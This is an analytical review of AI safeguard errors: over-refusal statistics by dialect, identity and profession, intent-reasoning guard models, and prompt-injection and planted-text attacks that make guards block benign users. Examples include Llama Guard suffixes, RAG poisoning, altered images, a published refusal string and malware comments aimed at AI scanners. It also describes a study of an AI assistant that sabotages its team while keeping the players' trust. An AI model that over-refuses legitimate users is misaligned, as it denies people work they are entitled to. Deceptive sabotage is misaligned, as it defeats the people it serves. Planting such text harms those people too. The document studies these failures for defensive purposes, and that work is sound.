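The article adds a real case but no second measurement of the wider pattern, for which Bianco cites the Scale paper. Talos sells incident-response services, so it has a commercial interest in how companies prepare for attacks. Still, Bianco sensibly advises security teams to record how often their AI tools refuse and to have a fallback ready. SC Media quotes another practitioner, Krell of Suzu Labs, who still uses Claude Opus 4.6 for security work because newer models increasingly block legitimate analysis of exploits. His experience is compatible with the forum results, since he works with actual attack code and most of the forum's benign questions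 presumably did not include any.

People drew different conclusions from the incident. Hugging Face's co-founder Clement Delangue, whose company benefits when people use open models, called for all defenders to have powerful models without restrictions. The company said in its disclosure that the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst quoted by CNA, argued for controlling who gets which capabilities instead of removing the safeguards. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its Trusted Access programme only after the attack. A company that applies for verified access only after an intrusion may be approved too late, since even Anthropic's two-day target for its lowest tier is long when an attacker is already inside.

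### Dialect, identity and profession

Systems can also misread users who are not security professionals. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) summarises earlier research which found that detectors of harmful content disproportionately flag African American English, even when the writer doesn't mention race. In another earlier experiment, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B withheld information more often when a short biography described the user as less educated, less proficient in English or from outside the US.

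Haq and Saldías tested whether dialect and stated identity have the same effect on chatbots. They asked two small open-weight models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, to complete 2,219 sentence openings about gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts stated that the user was a Black, white or Singaporean man. Others left identity out and phrased the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard American English. Stating a Black identity increased refusals, whereas dialect reduced the chance of refusal to almost zero. Dialect speakers also received more negative content about sensitive subjects, so fewer refusals did not simply mean better service.

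This does not contradict the research on detectors, because a chatbot may answer a message that a separate classifier would have flagged. The dialect was also artificial. The researchers wrote one instruction in each dialect and kept the rest of the prompt in standard English, so real speakers may fare differently.

Mentioning an identity can be enough to cause a refusal. In an example from *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), Llama 3 8B refused to respond to a user who said Judaism was their heritage and identity, on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory.

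In a broader comparison, *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) told 16 open-weight models to take on one of 15 personas while judging whether texts were offensive or polite, or whether one sentence followed from another. The models refused most often as a Black person (14.67% on average), then as a white person (12.34%), compared with about 4.5% as a woman or a man. The high rate for the white persona suggests that mentioning race, whichever race it was, caused many of these refusals. The personas described the model's role, not the user, so the rates don't show how often models refuse real people in these groups.

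The choice of model mattered much more than the persona. On the offensiveness task, the average refusal rate across personas ranged from 87.36% for Llama 2 13B to zero for Qwen2.5 32B. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues concluded that earlier work had overestimated the effect of personas. Newer models generally refused less, although Gemma 2 refused more than the first Gemma.

The same holds for biologists. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 research prompts about protein design, and refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The prompts included work on dangerous pathogens and toxins, so not every refusal was a mistake. The researchers, who all work for Applied Scientific Intelligence, did not vary the user's stated profession, but they tried four other versions of the developer's instructions on 36 of the prompts. Refusal rates changed by at most 6.7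 percentage points for the two Anthropic models in this test, and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the three from other companies. The effect of describing the setting can therefore vary widely between products.

When a detector wrongly flags a larger share of the benign users in one group, its flags are weaker evidence against that group's members. Suppose one user in 10,000 is hostile in each of two groups, and a detector catches 90% of hostile users in both but wrongly flags 0.5% of benign users in the first group and 2% in the second. A flagged user then has about a 1.8% chance of being hostile in the first group and 0.4% in the second. If harm is 100 times as bad as a wrong restriction, restricting a user is justified only when that chance is above about 1%, so the operator should restrict flagged users in the first group but not the second. An operator who knows only the combined error rate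 will treat both groups alike. Setting a separate threshold for each group would require the operator to record or guess people's dialect, religion or race, which many users would find worse than the original error. It is better to measure the detector's mistakes separately on volunteers or test data from each group, and to correct the detector before using it on real users.

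## Experiments with models that infer intent before they answer

The models in the competition study refused defenders whose requests resembled harmful text, and Campbell and colleagues wanted models to reason about intent instead. Some researchers have tried this by training a separate model to write out the good and bad reasons someone might have for a request before it decides what to do. Others compare the request with the job of the AI agent that receives it, or ignore the wording and look only at behaviour over time.

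### A guard model that rewrites borderline requests

A guard model is a small language model that checks messages before the main model answers them. Most guard models choose between two labels, safe and unsafe, so the system either answers a borderline request in full or refuses it. *IntentionReasoner* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained a guard to choose among four labels. Before choosing, the guard writes down a possible good intention behind the query, a possible harmful one, and what a safer wording should keep or change.

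| Label | Meaning | What happens to the query |
|---|---|---|
| Completely unharmful | Clearly harmless intent | Goes to the main model, sometimes in a clearer wording |
| Borderline unharmful | Mostly harmless, with a slight risk of misuse | Goes to the main model, sometimes in a clearer wording |
| Borderline harmful | High-risk topic or ambiguous intent | Goes to the main model in a safer wording |
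| Completely harmful | Explicit intent to do something dangerous or illegal | Refusal |

One test query asks where to find Princess Mononoke's tax records. The guard infers that the user may be curious or doing research, but may also want private financial data. It labels the query borderline unharmful and rewrites it to ask whether there are legal ways to get the records, and where to look "instead of unauthorized methods". The main model then answers the rewritten query.

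The user gets an answer, which is better than a refusal, but the guard's speculation about the user's motives leaves out why the question is harmless. Princess Mononoke is the heroine of an animated film, so she has no tax records. The rewrite also introduces unauthorised methods that the user never mentioned.

In another example, a user asks for their cleaner's social security number. The guard finds no possible good intention and refuses, although an American who employs a cleaner may need the number for a tax form. A model that infers intent can therefore refuse benign users whose purpose it fails to identify.

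### Training, results and a favourable definition

Shen and colleagues collected about 163,000 queries from the training sets of seven public collections. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the reasoning, labels and rewrites for the guard's initial training. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on about 24,000 examples, rewarding correct labels, safe and useful rewrites, and brevity. The guard received half credit for labelling a completely harmful query as borderline harmful, but none for the opposite mistake, which encouraged it to rewrite rather than refuse.

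The table gives average results on six benchmarks.

| Guard model | Harmful queries missed | Harmless queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 37.1% | 7.2% |
| WildGuard 7B | 5.6% | 20.4% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 6.6% | 18.4% |
| IntentionReasoner 7B, before reinforcement learning | 4.7% | 4.1% |
| IntentionReasoner 7B, final version | 1.2% | 0.0% |

GuardReasoner also writes out reasoning before it gives a label, but it has only two labels. It did little better than WildGuard, which doesn't write out reasoning. So in this comparison, reasoning alone did not reduce either kind of error much.

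IntentionReasoner's 0.0% over-refusal rate depends on a favourable definition. Any unsafe label on a harmless query counts as an over-refusal for the other guards, but only the label "completely harmful" counts for IntentionReasoner. Its rate would still be zero if it had labelled half of all harmless queries "borderline harmful" and rewritten them. Shen and colleagues accepted that label in the training data for harmless prompts that imitate attacks, and they did not publish the share of harmless queries that the guard altered. Anthropic's refusal figures for Fable 5 have a similar gap, since a fallback to Opus does not count as a refusal.

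Two other features of the test probably inflate the guard's results. Four of the six benchmarks come from collections that also supplied its training data, though it did equally well on the other two. WildGuard supplied the reward for the rewrites during reinforcement learning and also judged their safety in the test, so the guard may have learned to produce rewrites that WildGuard in particular rates highly. On a separate test with a different judge, all three versions of the guard did slightly worse after reinforcement learning, with the 7B version letting through 0.5% of attacks, up from 0.4%.

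That separate test used 50 harmful requests, five jailbreak methods and four target models, for a total of 1,000 attempts. Without a guard, 570 succeeded. WildGuard reduced that number to 56, GuardReasoner to 90 and IntentionReasoner to five. This is strong evidence that IntentionReasoner resists known attacks. However, none of the attacks was designed to fool it, so the test did not measure what an adversary could achieve by adapting to it.

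The results for usefulness are mixed. When the guard rewrote ordinary queries for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, GPT-4o chose Qwen's answers over a reference model's 41.3% of the time, compared with 36.1% without rewriting. After correcting for length, the rate was 36.5% with rewriting and 36.9% without, so the apparent gain came from longer answers. For the stronger DeepSeek-V3, rewriting lowered the corrected rate from 66.3% to 62.5%. Shen and colleagues recommend rewriting only borderline queries for strong models.

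GPT-4o also gave the rewrites of 200 borderline queries an average score of 8.5 out of 10. That score combines safety, relevance and usefulness, so a safe rewrite could score well even if it changed what the user was asking.

*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) found that existing guards that reason do not consistently outperform those that don't. Its own guard, ARBITER, constructs both a safe and an unsafe reading of each prompt before choosing between them. Intent may be more useful as a training signal. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports that combining human descriptions of users' intent with training in reasoning produced its best classifiers, although it tested them only on single prompts. *DT-Guard* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used intent and reasoning in training but left out the reasoning at run time for speed.

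*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports that a successor to ARBITER missed 3.30% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 9.05% of harmless ones on WildJailbreak, one of the six benchmarks that Shen and colleagues used. Of the prompts it flagged, 99% were harmful, but the published rates imply that about nine in ten of all the test prompts were harmful. If one prompt in 10,000 were harmful, the same error rates would mean that only about 0.1% of flagged prompts were harmful.

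### Judging a request by the agent's purpose

A guard that reasons about intent still has to guess what the user intends. In *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, Copty, Haiby and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) avoid part of this problem with a system that uses the agent's purpose, which its operator knows and a user cannot change by lying.

The system first builds an Intent Profile, a structured description of the agent's mission, permitted tasks, tools, data and prohibited behaviour. It draws on the organisation's policies, the role the agent fills and the developer's configuration. If these conflict, the organisation's policies take precedence over the role, and the role over the configuration. The system needs to do this only once per agent, unless the policies or configuration change. It then compares each interaction with the profile and sorts it into one of four classes:

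- An attack has an explicit aim of compromising security, such as stealing data or getting round a control, whatever the agent's job.
- Legitimate use has no such aim and fits the profile.
- Repurposing is a deliberate attempt to make the agent do a job outside its profile, without an attack.
- A scope violation is any other request that does not fit.

A security agent may legitimately analyse a malicious instruction found in an email, while a travel-planning agent has no reason to follow that instruction. A detector that checks only the text would treat both cases alike.

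The system must still judge the user's state of mind when it recognises attack objectives and when it tells deliberate repurposing from an honest mistake. The profile also helps less when the agent's job is broad. A travel planner's profile rules out many requests, but a coding agent such as Codex is partly meant for security work, so its profile could not distinguish a penetration tester from a criminal who asks for the same exploit.

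### The Intent Profile in three experiments

Copty and colleagues tested whether the profile helps classify interactions before the agent acts. They fixed the correct label of each sample in advance, and a language model wrote the agent's policies and the interaction to match it. After automatic checks, 887 samples for 35 invented agents remained. The researchers read 100 of these and judged 98 to be correctly labelled.

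The same classifier, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, received three different amounts of information. The scores are F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high.

| Information available | Legitimate use | Scope violation | Repurposing | Attack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction only | 60% | 2% | 70% | 41% | 43% |
| Interaction, policies and configuration | 64% | 8% | 57% | 50% | 45% |
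| Interaction and Intent Profile | 82% | 76% | 86% | 72% | 79% |

The raw documents contained the same rules and helped very little, so most of the gain came from organising the information. The profile's explicit list of boundaries probably made scope violations much easier to recognise. The comparison may also favour the profile somewhat, because MAI-Thinking-1, the model that extracted the profiles, had earlier classified which samples were clear enough to keep.

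The improvement for benign users was smaller than the averages suggest. When the classifier used the profile instead of the raw documents, the share of legitimate requests it recognised rose by 7.2 percentage points. The share mistaken for repurposing fell by 16 points, but the share mistaken for scope violations rose by about eight. Users may find the second error less insulting, but either can lead to a refusal.

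The researchers next tested whether a monitor could detect misbehaviour after the agent had acted. They used AgentDojo, an existing test in which adversaries hide instructions in the emails, documents and other material that an agent reads. Four simulated agents running on GPT-4o produced 10,536 usable runs, of which 10,439 contained an attack. The monitor had to find the 2,480 attacks that succeeded. The labels did not depend on judgement by a language model, because the software could check whether an attack had changed the simulated accounts or files.

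| Monitor | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of the run only | 84.3% | 65.3% | 70.1% |
| Record and agent configuration | 89.7% | 68.4% | 91.4% |
| Record and Intent Profile | 94.9% | 75.9% | 93.3% |
| AlignmentCheck, an existing monitor | 90.9% | 95.9% | 91.2% |

The profile-based monitor had the highest AUC. At the threshold used for precision and recall, however, the published figures imply that it flagged about 9% of the runs it should not have flagged, compared with about 1% for AlignmentCheck. A stricter threshold should reduce this difference, since the profile-based monitor did particularly well at low false-positive rates. These percentages are weak evidence about ordinary use, because only 97 runs contained no attack. The experiment also did not test judgements about users, because AgentDojo assumes that the user is honest.

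Finally, Copty and colleagues used the profile to change what the agent receives. One version rewrites or blocks the incoming content, much as IntentionReasoner does. The other adds the profile's limits to the agent's standing instructions. For comparison, they tested DataFilter, which removes suspicious instructions from the input, and a prompt format modelled on StruQ, an earlier defence that separates trusted instructions from untrusted text. GPT-5.6 Luna simulated the agents' responses, and another model judged whether the agent had done what the user asked.

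| Protection | Legitimate requests completed | Scope violations refused | Repurposing refused | Attacks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 49% | 85% | 44% |
| DataFilter | 90% | 67% | 90% | 66% |
| StruQ-style format | 97% | 67% | 91% | 64% |
| Profile in the instructions | 94% | 77% | 96% | 64% |
| Profile used to rewrite input | 91% | 85% | 96% | 66% |

Legitimate requests failed three times as often with profile-based rewriting (9%, up from 3%) and twice as often when the profile was added to the instructions. The rewriting version refused 22 percentage points more attacks than an unprotected agent. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, the extra refusals would outweigh the extra failures only if an attack did about 2,700 times as much harm as a failed request. The StruQ-style format raised the refusal rate for attacks by 20 points with no measured loss to legitimate users.

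The profile helped most clearly in refusing requests outside the agent's scope, but the users who make those requests are benign by definition. A company may reasonably not want its travel planner to write essays, and refusing on those grounds does not imply that the user is malicious. These refusals keep the agent to its assigned task, but they do not show that the system has become better at recognising adversaries.

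### Detecting an adversary from behaviour

A system could also ignore what people say about their purpose and watch what they do. *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs* (Musaffar, Singh and Bullo, 2026) tested whether language models can do this. The study looked for adversarial intent in an AI assistant rather than a person, so it offers only indirect evidence about judging users.

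The experiment used records of 25 teams, each with three people and one AI assistant, playing 25 rounds of trivia. The assistant only suggested answers and sent no messages. It was helpful for the first ten rounds. In the last 15 it tried to make the team lose, but gave good advice on some questions to keep the players' trust. It attacked in 260 of those 375 rounds across all teams. Four OpenAI models then acted as observers. They received the players' chat, everyone's choice of answer and how far each player trusted the others, but not the questions.

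The paper is inconsistent about whether the observers could see which answers were correct. According to its description of the method, they could not, but the published instructions to the observers list the correct option as part of the data. If they did see it, their task was much easier than judging advice without knowing whether it is right.

The observers classified stretches of one, five or ten rounds. Half of the longer stretches came from the helpful phase and half from the adversarial phase, so random guessing would score 50% on those.

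| Observer | Ten rounds | Five rounds | One round |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 82.0% | 82.4% | Flagged nothing |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 79.4% | Flagged nothing |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 69.4% | 50.0% | Flagged nothing |
| GPT-4o | 51.2% | Not reported | Flagged nothing |
| GPT-4.1-mini after fine-tuning | Not tested | 82.6% | Caught every attack but flagged about 18% of normal rounds |

The strongest models did about as well with five rounds as with ten. GPT-4.1-mini labelled every five-round stretch helpful, but the shorter evidence may not be the only cause, because the model was asked to reason in the ten-round test and not in the five-round one. With one round, every model without fine-tuning judged every assistant helpful.

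Musaffar and colleagues call this a benign bias and compare it to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to be too agreeable. A simpler explanation for at least part of it is that the instructions told the observers an honest assistant would sometimes be wrong, especially on hard questions. One bad suggestion was therefore weak evidence of sabotage, and a cautious observer should wait for more. The bias was still harmful here, because 42% of all rounds contained an attack.

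Fine-tuning on 50 single rounds raised recall from zero to 100%, but the observer wrongly flagged 17.8% of normal rounds, partly because half of its training examples were attacks. Musaffar and colleagues then required several flagged rounds before accusing the assistant, much like the Gandalf lockout. Accuracy peaked at about 78% with a limit of three flagged rounds.

A three-flag limit becomes less fair to honest participants the longer they stay. If the observer's errors were independent, about 26% of assistants that remained helpful would reach three flags within ten rounds, and about 85% within 25. Counting only recent flags would prevent much of this build-up.

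The data set is also small, and helpful rounds always come early in the game and harmful ones late, so a fine-tuned observer may partly have learned to recognise the end of a game. The ten-round test had only 50 samples, so o3's 82% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Musaffar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test an adversary who knows about the observer and tries to look cooperative.

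### The cost of suspecting innocent-looking requests

People can disguise harmful requests as innocent ones. Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, tested three defences against this and measured how often each refused harmless questions. The harmless questions came from XSTest, a set of 250 legitimate questions that sound sensitive, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). The table gives the results for Qwen-2.5, the only model on which they measured over-refusal.

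| Defence | Disguised harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 4% |
| Instruction to analyse the user's intent | 55% | 16% |
| Instruction to consider how the answer could be used | 40% | 8% |
| Fine-tuning on written analyses of intent | 25% | 25% |

Every defence stopped some attacks but also made the model refuse more harmless questions. Fine-tuning stopped the most attacks, but it raised the number of harmless questions refused from ten to about 62 of the 250. Like the borderline prompts in the Gandalf experiment, these questions were written to sound dangerous, so refusal rates would be lower on ordinary traffic.

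On this model, asking about the consequences of the answer worked better than asking about the user's intent. It let through fewer attacks and caused half as many wrongful refusals. On GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, the instruction about intent was better at stopping attacks. With it, 16% and 12% of attacks succeeded, compared with 50% and 44% with the instruction about consequences. Ding and colleagues conclude that analysing intent is more effective against disguised requests. That may be true of stronger models, but there are no over-refusal figures for them, so it is unclear whether stopping more attacks also meant refusing more benign users.

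### What a stated purpose can establish

A stated purpose is most informative when it is harmful. Few benign users say they want to break into a stranger's account, so a model that refuses such requests will rarely be wrong, although novelists and people making jokes are exceptions.

A stated innocent purpose is much weaker evidence because anyone can claim one, and it becomes weaker still once a system grants requests because of it. Suppose that half of the benign people who ask for an exploit say they need it to test their own server, and only 10% of the hostile ones do. The statement then divides the odds of hostility by five. If the model starts answering everyone who says this, adversaries will learn to say it too. Once they all do, the statement doubles the odds of hostility, and benign users who honestly describe their work look worse than those who say nothing.

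More reasoning about the wording cannot solve this problem, because benign and malicious users can send the same words. Past behaviour is harder to fake than a sentence, but the trivia assistant behaved well for ten rounds before it began acting against its team. Checks on identity or authorisation help more, though they are subject to the limits of verified access.

A system can still use a stated purpose without believing it, by giving an answer that serves that purpose and little else. GPT-5.5 did something similar when it offered a scanner for the React flaw instead of an exploit. An honest administrator gets what they need, though a penetration tester may not, and someone who lied gets little help with breaking in.

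## Attacks that make safeguards block benign users

An adversary can deliberately cause false positives by making a benign user's requests look hostile. The system then refuses the requests or suspends the user. The adversary doesn't need to get a harmful answer from the system for this attack to work.

### Locking someone else out of an account

In the oldest version of this attack, anyone who knows a username can lock the owner out of the account. Many websites lock an account after several wrong passwords to stop thieves from guessing, so the attacker enters wrong passwords until the account locks. MITRE, a US research organisation, rates the likelihood of such lockouts as high in *CAPEC-2*, an entry in its catalogue of attack patterns. It also warns in *Brute Force Mitigation* that too strict a lockout policy can lock every account and make a system unusable.

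The simplest remedy is a lock that expires. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on web security, suggests that 5 to 30 minutes may be a good compromise. This helps an owner who mistyped a password, but a saboteur can run the same script again whenever the lock expires. MITRE's list of remedies, as reproduced by the vulnerability database GCVE, includes lockouts that grow with each failure until the account locks completely. Growing lockouts hinder a thief, who needs the account to stay open, but help a saboteur who is trying to keep the owner out.

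Another remedy is to consider the IP address as well as the username, so that the site can block the address sending wrong passwords while the owner signs in from home. However, an attacker with a botnet has many addresses. The site can also slow each attempt without locking anyone out, for instance by giving the user's computer a puzzle to solve.

Exempting important accounts from lockout creates a new weakness. Extreme Networks' *Denial of service implications* explains that the company's products never lock certain administrator accounts, so attackers may try to guess those passwords instead.

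### The 2024 study of language-model safeguards

*LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) gave the first detailed account of attacks that make language model safeguards block benign users. A few months earlier, *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) had shown that planted documents could stop a model from answering questions about a document collection. Zhang and colleagues instead studied attacks that trigger false positives in the safeguard.

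The researchers considered four attackers. Two insert a short piece of text into the victim's requests. One of these two has a copy of the safeguard model, and the other can only send it queries. The text could be placed in a prompt template, which is wording that a program adds to everything its user sends. An attacker might alter the template through a flaw in the program, or persuade people to download a doctored one. The other two attackers corrupt the model through its training data, so that it refuses safe requests either generally or only when a harmless-looking phrase is present.

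The researchers tested the inserted text on three chatbots and three versions of Llama Guard, Meta's open-weight guard model. They added it to safe requests that included general questions, programming, mathematics and logic puzzles. The table shows the share of these requests that were blocked when the text came at the end.

| Safeguard | Attacker has the model | Attacker can only query it | Text developed on Llama Guard 3 |
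|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96.3% | Not reported | 27.8% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 97.2% | Not reported | 65.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 98.8% | 85.1% | Not applicable |
| Vicuna 7B | 99.9% | Not reported | 54.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | Not possible | 52.7% | Not reported |
| GPT-4o | Not possible | 15.5% | 0.7% |

For Llama Guard 3, the inserted text in the first column was only about 40 characters long. Newer versions of Llama Guard were more vulnerable, especially when the text appeared at a random place in the request, where the share of blocked requests rose from 53.5% for the first version to 83.5% for the third. Short requests were easier to block than long ones.

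GPT-4o was much more resistant. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because it reasons before answering, but GPT-4o is not usually classed as a reasoning model, so the cause is unclear. GPT-4o also resisted corrupted training data. After training on this data, GPT-3.5 refused 77.8% of safe requests when a trigger phrase was present, while GPT-4o refused 12.5%.

An attacker who can change files on a victim's computer could usually do something worse than block requests, but this attack has the advantage of being hard to notice. The victim sees a service that keeps refusing requests and has little reason to suspect the template.

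### Defences that weakened the safeguard

Zhang and colleagues tried two existing defences on the open models. One randomly alters each request before checking it, and the other adds text optimised to counteract an attack. They report that the defences could lower the share of blocked requests "to at least 40%", which could mean either that the share fell to 40% or less, or that it never fell below 40%.

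Either way, the protection reduced recall on unsafe requests to below 30% and raised the false-positive rate on ordinary requests above 10%. Suppose a defence cut the share of attacked requests that were blocked from 98.8% to 40%, and the safeguard had previously blocked almost no ordinary requests. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the defence would restore more safe requests than it blocked only if at least one safe request in seven contained the attacker's text. Few services face attacks on that scale, so leaving the defence on permanently would hurt benign users more than the attack does.

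### Follow-up work in 2025 and 2026

*A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) described the approach as novel, and later researchers found ways to reach victims without access to their computers. In *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025), Suo, Shang and colleagues planted documents in collections that a model searches before it answers. With one planted document per question, GPT-4 failed to answer 79% of the questions in one collection and about 25% in two others. The researchers counted only questions the system had answered before the attack. They also counted "I don't know" as a failure, so some failures may not have been safety refusals.

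Several obvious defences did not work. Rewording the user's question left the attack slightly stronger in one test and slightly weaker in another. Deleting exact duplicates had almost no effect because each planted document was unique. Retrieving more documents per question raised the failure rate. A check for unnatural wording was more promising, though the researchers expected that attackers could evade it by writing more fluently.

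*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) describes planted text that leads a model to give polite, evasive answers with no useful content. Unlike a refusal, such an answer may not show the user that something has gone wrong, and an operator who counts refusals would miss it.

Attackers can also use images. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, made small changes to photographs of everyday scenes. In the main test, the larger changes caused four open guard models to wrongly block 76% to 86% of requests. The attackers could also choose which violation the guard model reported. When they aimed for sex-related crimes, Llama Guard 3 Vision gave that label to about 80% of the altered images. An operator might treat such a flag far more seriously than an ordinary one.

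The attack required a copy of the guard model, and an image made for one model fooled another at most 3.7% of the time. Operators who keep their models private are therefore much safer from this method. Compressing or blurring the images beforehand only reduced the success rate from 78% to between 61% and 71%.

*From Shield to Target* (2026) reports a different attack, in which planted text makes a guard model reason for so long that it slows the agent it protects by a factor of up to 148. When several agents share one guard, a single document can delay all of them. If the system lets actions through when the guard runs out of time, the delay also removes the protection.

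No one appears to have publicly tested the October 2024 attack on the classifiers that OpenAI and Anthropic use now. Suo and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, and Shi and colleagues tested only open guard models. GPT-4o's results give some reason to expect that newer commercial models would resist crude versions of the attack, but they don't show how a separate classifier would respond.

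### Planted text outside the laboratory

For a time, anyone could stop Anthropic's Claude with a test string that the company had published so developers could check how their software handled refusals. In *Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, Frichette explained that an outsider could put the string in a support ticket, shared chat or web page that Claude would read. If the string stayed in the conversation history, every later request failed too. The blogger Aphyr demonstrated this with test pages, and Claude ended the conversations in which it read them.

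The string also interrupted an agent in real use. According to *The Refusal String Attack* (2026), a March blog post written in the voice of an AI agent, someone left the string on the agent's Wikipedia talk page, and its session ended each time it fetched that page. Frichette reports that Anthropic had patched the behaviour by May 2026. This fix was comparatively easy because the string had no other use, whereas a safeguard cannot simply ignore text about weapons.

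Malware developers have used such text to interfere with AI tools that examine their code. Zscaler says that on 8 June 2026 a campaign called Hades began placing text aimed at AI scanners in malicious packages on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. SecurityWeek reports that this wave affected at least 29 packages. An analysis quoted in Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) describes text about nuclear and biological weapons in a code comment, which the computer skips but a language model may read. The security company ESET found a similar comment in a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used against a target in Ukraine.

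These attacks were real, but neither account identifies a defender whose tool was stopped by the text. According to the analysis that Schneier quotes, the trick works only against poorly designed AI scanners, because conventional malware detection still catches the malware. The risk nonetheless appears to be real, because commercial models refused to analyse Hugging Face's logs in July even though nobody is known to have written the attack commands to cause a refusal.

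If a security team's software treats a scan without a result as clean, a model's refusal to analyse malware lets the malware in, which may be a bigger problem than losing the answer. ESET recommends running further checks when output is missing and not relying on a single language model to decide whether code is safe.

### From one flag to a suspension

Flags that an attacker triggers do the most harm when they count towards restricting a user's whole account. Shi and colleagues mention escalating enforcement when describing the threat but did not test it, and there appears to be no documented case of someone losing an AI account because of planted text.

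A hypothetical company has 200 developers, who each send a coding agent 100 requests a day. Over a month of 20 working days, that makes 400,000 requests. An attacker plants text on a public documentation page, which the agent reads in one request in 1,000, at random. The safeguard flags every such request, producing 400 flags a month. The table shows what the company loses under different rules if each suspension lasts a week (five working days). All figures are illustrative.

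| Rule | Who is suspended | Requests lost |
|---|---|---|
| Block the flagged request only | Nobody | 400 |
| Suspend a developer at the third flag in a month | About 65 developers | About 32,000 |
| The same, but the text stays in the conversation and triggers repeated flags | About 173 developers | About 86,000 |
| Suspend the organisation at the 50th flag | All 200 developers | 100,000 in the first suspension |

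The attacker does the same work in every row. Under the last rule, the company reaches 50 flags on the third day. OpenAI's API rules allow it to suspend a whole organisation, although a customer that supplies safety identifiers may limit the suspension to individual users.

The third row is the most worrying for agents, because agents include earlier text in later requests. A developer whose agent reads the page once can get three flags within minutes. An attacker targeting one person might need only a single email that the person's AI assistant reads.

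### Testing the countermeasures

The evidence for expiry, review and appeal comes mainly from login systems, and nobody appears to have published a test of them against flags that attackers induce on an AI service. Applying them to the example at least shows where each would fail.

**Attributing flags to their source.** The operator could block a request that contains dangerous text from a web page but not count the flag against the user. In the example, this prevents all the suspensions, but 400 requests are still lost. Similarly, a login system can block the address that sends wrong passwords instead of locking the account. However, an adversary could then keep flags off his own account by putting harmful instructions on a web page and telling the agent to follow them. The operator can reduce this risk by checking who else has read the page. If the page produces flags on 200 accounts, it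 is probably the cause. That check does not help the victim of a single targeted email, or someone whose prompt template has been altered so that the attacker's text looks like their own.

If the flag count reset every week, about 11 developers would reach three flags in a month, compared with 65 without the reset. However, a patient adversary could stay below the limit by making two risky requests a week. The reset also would not protect developers when one planted text produces several flags in the same session.

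**Human review before suspension.** A reviewer would see at once that one of Shi's altered photographs showed a harmless scene. Zhang's inserted text is harder to judge, because a string of odd words after an ordinary question could look like the user's own jailbreak attempt. The workload for one company is manageable. Its 65 reviews would take about five and a half hours at 12 cases an hour, the rate Erbacher assumed for security alarms. But if 100,000 developers used the same page in the same way, the reviews would take about 2,700 hours. Real adversaries would wait in the same queue, though the operator could still restrict them in the meantime by blocking individual requests.

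An appeal process that restored each account after one working day instead of five would cut the loss from about 32,000 requests to 6,500. The process must also withstand adversaries who claim that someone else planted the flagged text. OWASP similarly warns that self-service unlocking must be secure enough that an attacker can't use it. A record of where each flagged passage came from would let the operator check whether it was planted.

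Benign users need some of that record too, because they cannot contest a flag on text they have never seen. The operator could name the page or file that triggered the flag without quoting the passage. An honest developer would then know what to remove or report, and an adversary would learn less about the detector than if the operator quoted the exact wording.
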